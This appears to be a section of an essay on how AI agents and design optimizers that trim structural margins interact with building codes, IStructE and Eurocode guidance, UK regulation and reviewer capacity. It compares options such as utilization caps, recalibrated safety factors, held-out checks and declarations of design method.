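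The advice that engineers should ask a language model for the method and then do the calculation themselves is already dated. It is supported by an answer ChatGPT gave in June 2025, and newer agents leave the arithmetic to engineering software. Using a different language model is therefore not enough to make a check independent, because a checker who used the designer's analysis program and wind loads would repeat any errors in them. IStructE also expects the designer and checker to use separate analysis software, which is probably the more important half of the rule for agents.

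IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* covers how firms should manage AI. It recommends that they tell clients how they use AI, have a senior engineer review AI designs, and give staff a way to report concerns and shut down unsafe tools. IStructE also notes that many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design, and asks whether a firm that uses AI for design meets this requirement. The Eurocodes similarly assume that competent people choose the structural system.

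### European and British law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts, and systems used for listed purposes, such as the safe operation of critical infrastructure like road traffic and water supply. The 2024 text does not list the structural design of buildings, so a program that sizes beams for an engineer appears to fall outside the high-risk class. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which would change little for such a program.

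In England, a regulator must approve the design of a high-rise residential building before construction starts, and designers of all buildings must be competent for the work they take on. These duties fall on people and firms, so a designer who uses an AI agent still has to meet them. They make it possible to hold someone responsible, but they do not require a larger safety margin for a design that an optimizer has trimmed.

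The regulator grew out of a review that Judith Hackitt led after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. Hackitt, a former chair of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, returned to the subject in a lecture on 23 September 2026. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' report on the lecture, *‘There are no new accidents, just different people making the same mistakes’*, quotes her as warning that society cannot let AI "run rampant" and must consider its risks as it develops. She was speaking about AI in general, not structural design.

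Her earlier findings on Grenfell are more relevant here. They describe "a highly prescriptive set of rules, but with little or no enforcement", and people who saw their own tasks in isolation from the purpose of providing safe buildings. Many knew that others were cutting corners. The public inquiry found that Grenfell's outer walls broke the building regulations, so it is not an example of a compliant design that turned out to be unsafe. But it does show that there can be a long list of rules without anyone checking whether the whole building is safe, and an agent that only works through such a list will not make that check.

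### No change to safety factors

None of these bodies reports that a code committee has changed, or proposed to change, its safety factors, calibration or checking rules because of AI or automated optimization. Their guidance covers who checks a design and how, and does not change the required strength.

The debate about margins has continued separately. In *The future of structural design*, Norman (2025) uses reliability theory to question common assumptions about over-design and safety margins. The book's publisher, IStructE, presents it as a "what if" exploration and not as technical guidance. Concern about over-design could lead to smaller margins just as agents begin to remove the spare capacity above them.

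### What a reviewer can catch

*Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) summarizes IStructE's review of more than 900 reports to the CROSS safety scheme. Digital processes played a part in 43 percent of them. Calculation errors accounted for 22 percent of all reports, errors in building models for 13 percent and incorrect use of monitoring for 8 percent. Because reporting is voluntary, these figures do not show how common such errors are across all designs.

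Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told the American Society of Civil Engineers that a model the firm had tested on the professional engineering exam scored about 70 percent. He argued that if AI systems are eventually right 98 percent of the time, the 2 percent they get wrong will be harder to identify.

This does not necessarily mean more errors will get through. If 30 of every 100 answers are wrong and a reviewer catches nine in ten of the mistakes, three get through. If only two are wrong, at most two can get through, even if the reviewer catches nothing. But each missed error is more dangerous in a structure without spare capacity, so a more accurate designer could make fewer mistakes and still produce more failures.

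Reviewers also have limited time. An agent can redesign the whole frame every time the architect moves a wall, and each version needs a fresh review. This is a more realistic problem than the thousands of designs that agents can generate in a week, because a reviewer needs to see only those a client might build. Nawari and Lawal (2026), in *An Agentic AI System for Roof Design Compliance Using Computer Vision*, note that checking a design against the rules can already take several weeks to several months where building departments are short of staff.

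Nawari and Lawal built a system of AI agents to help with this work and tested it on 60 decisions from 15 roof projects in Florida. The best language model got about two of the decisions wrong, an accuracy of 97 percent. If a building required 100 such decisions and the errors were independent, a checker with this accuracy would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting them all right. A combined system might do worse, because the researchers tested reading drawings separately from reasoning about the rules.

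Such a tool could still save reviewers a lot of time, but even a perfect one would approve a building that satisfies every clause by the smallest possible amount. Someone has to use the time saved to look for problems the clauses do not cover.

In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, Prevatt (2026) doubts that the profession is preparing people to do this. He argues that firms already reward engineers for showing that they followed procedures, and that AI continues this trend. Engineers develop judgment by following projects from design through construction and seeing how the structures perform, which is harder if they only handle separate tasks. His essay offers no measurements, but IStructE has a similar worry and suggests keeping AI tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown they understand the process themselves.

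Prevatt also describes a danger that the rules have left out. After a tornado struck Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers identified practical ways to make houses more resistant to extreme winds, but model codes for houses have still not systematically adopted them. A reviewer who knows this research can recommend stronger connections but has little power to require them if the drawings meet the code.

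### Grounds for refusing a compliant design

Existing rules give reviewers some grounds to refuse a design. EN 1990 requires that events such as an explosion, an impact or the consequences of human error do not cause damage out of proportion to the cause. A reviewer can cite this robustness clause to refuse a frame that would collapse after losing one column, even if every member passes its strength check.

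Consequence classes group buildings by how much harm a failure would do. For the highest class, an annex to EN 1990 recommends that a separate organization check the design. The checker can repeat the analysis with different software and reject the design if the results disagree. Engineers Europe advises engineers not to approve an unusual layout if they don't understand why it works.

This response works well for large and important buildings whose checkers have time and independence. It works less well for ordinary offices and apartment blocks, where a colleague in the same firm may do the recommended check. The client often pays the reviewer and can look for a more agreeable one, as shipowners did with classification societies. A reviewer who refuses to approve a design without citing a specific clause also has to persuade the client that the extra cost is worthwhile.

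A numerical robustness requirement is easier to enforce, but it also gives an optimizer another limit to design up to. For many mid-rise buildings, one Eurocode method is to imagine removing each column in turn. The recommended limit on the resulting damage is 15 percent of the floor or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two adjacent storeys. If the bays are 7 metres square, losing a column at the edge of the building could bring down two of them, or 98 square metres, which just passes if the floor is larger than about 650 square metres. An optimizer could choose 7-metre bays at the edge for this reason alone. The building would still be more robust than one designed without the rule, but the reviewer would again have a design that barely meets the limit and no clause to cite against it.

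### Comparing possible rule changes

A committee that wanted to respond to optimization directly could cap utilization below 1.0 or recalibrate the partial factors. The table shows the effect of each option in the running example. The recalibration figures assume a 13 percent increase in required strength, enough to return the earlier twenty-member frame under one shared load to a β of 3.8. All figures are fifty-year failure probabilities.

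| Rule | Frame with all twenty members at the permitted limit | Member from the best-looking of 100 layouts | Member with its strength halved by an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present factors | 7 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 |
| 13 percent more strength | 7 in 100,000 | 7 in 100,000 | 1 in 9 |
| Utilization capped at 0.80 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |

The cap is simple, and a reviewer can check it in minutes. It gives the most protection in the table because it requires 25 percent more strength. But applying it to every member would lose much of the steel and carbon savings that engineers hope for. Limiting it to connections, transfer slabs and other members whose failure would be especially harmful would lose much less. The cap would not protect against dangers that the calculation ignores, such as an I-joist burning through.

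Limiting the cap to AI designs would be hard to enforce, because a firm could avoid it by having an engineer adjust a few beams and describe the design as manual. The extra strength is also needed because of the search, so a conventional program that compares 100 layouts and trims the best one creates the same risk as a language model that does so.

To recalibrate, committees would use their existing method but include complete optimized structures in the sample. The 13 percent figure suits a frame with every member at its limit and no redundancy. It would be wasteful for a frame with only one member at its limit, because such a frame is already close to the target. A factor that depended on redundancy and on the number of members near their limits would be fairer, though more complicated. Recalibration is also slow: the American load factors took about four years, and agents may change the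 mix of designs much faster.

Held-out checks can be applied to a new kind of design before a committee understands it. If the code required a design to pass an additional analysis chosen by the checker, reviewers would also have the grounds they now lack for rejecting a design. Engineers could reasonably object to having to meet a requirement they could not see in advance. A code could address this by publishing the kind of check and the pass mark but not the particular earthquake record or imperfection.

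The pass mark for the second analysis needs some tolerance. Suppose the results differ from those of the first analysis by about 10 percent in either direction. A pass mark set at the code limit would reject half of the sound designs that are exactly at that limit. A pass mark 15 percent above the limit would reject only about 8 percent of them, and would still reject 89 percent of designs whose true demand is 30 percent higher than the first analysis predicted.

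The easiest change would be to require engineers to declare their design method, and guidance has begun to move this way. IStructE asks for a record of the language model used, and Engineers Europe asks engineers to document AI use that influences technical decisions. For an optimized structure, the name of the model matters less than how the optimizer searched for a design. A useful declaration would list the constraints, the calculation methods available to the optimizer, the number of layouts it compared and any checks it did not include.

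With this information, a reviewer could judge how much to distrust the result. In the earlier example, the best-looking of 100 layouts needs about 13 percent more strength to make up for the selection, or about 6 percent if the layouts share most of the error. A dishonest or careless firm could understate the number of layouts, so the reviewer would need the agent's logs.

A declaration could help a reviewer choose which held-out checks to run. It could also help with recalibration, which has long lacked data on how common different design situations are. If firms submitted their declarations to a central register, along with the final utilization of each member, committees would have a sample of real optimized structures for the next calibration.
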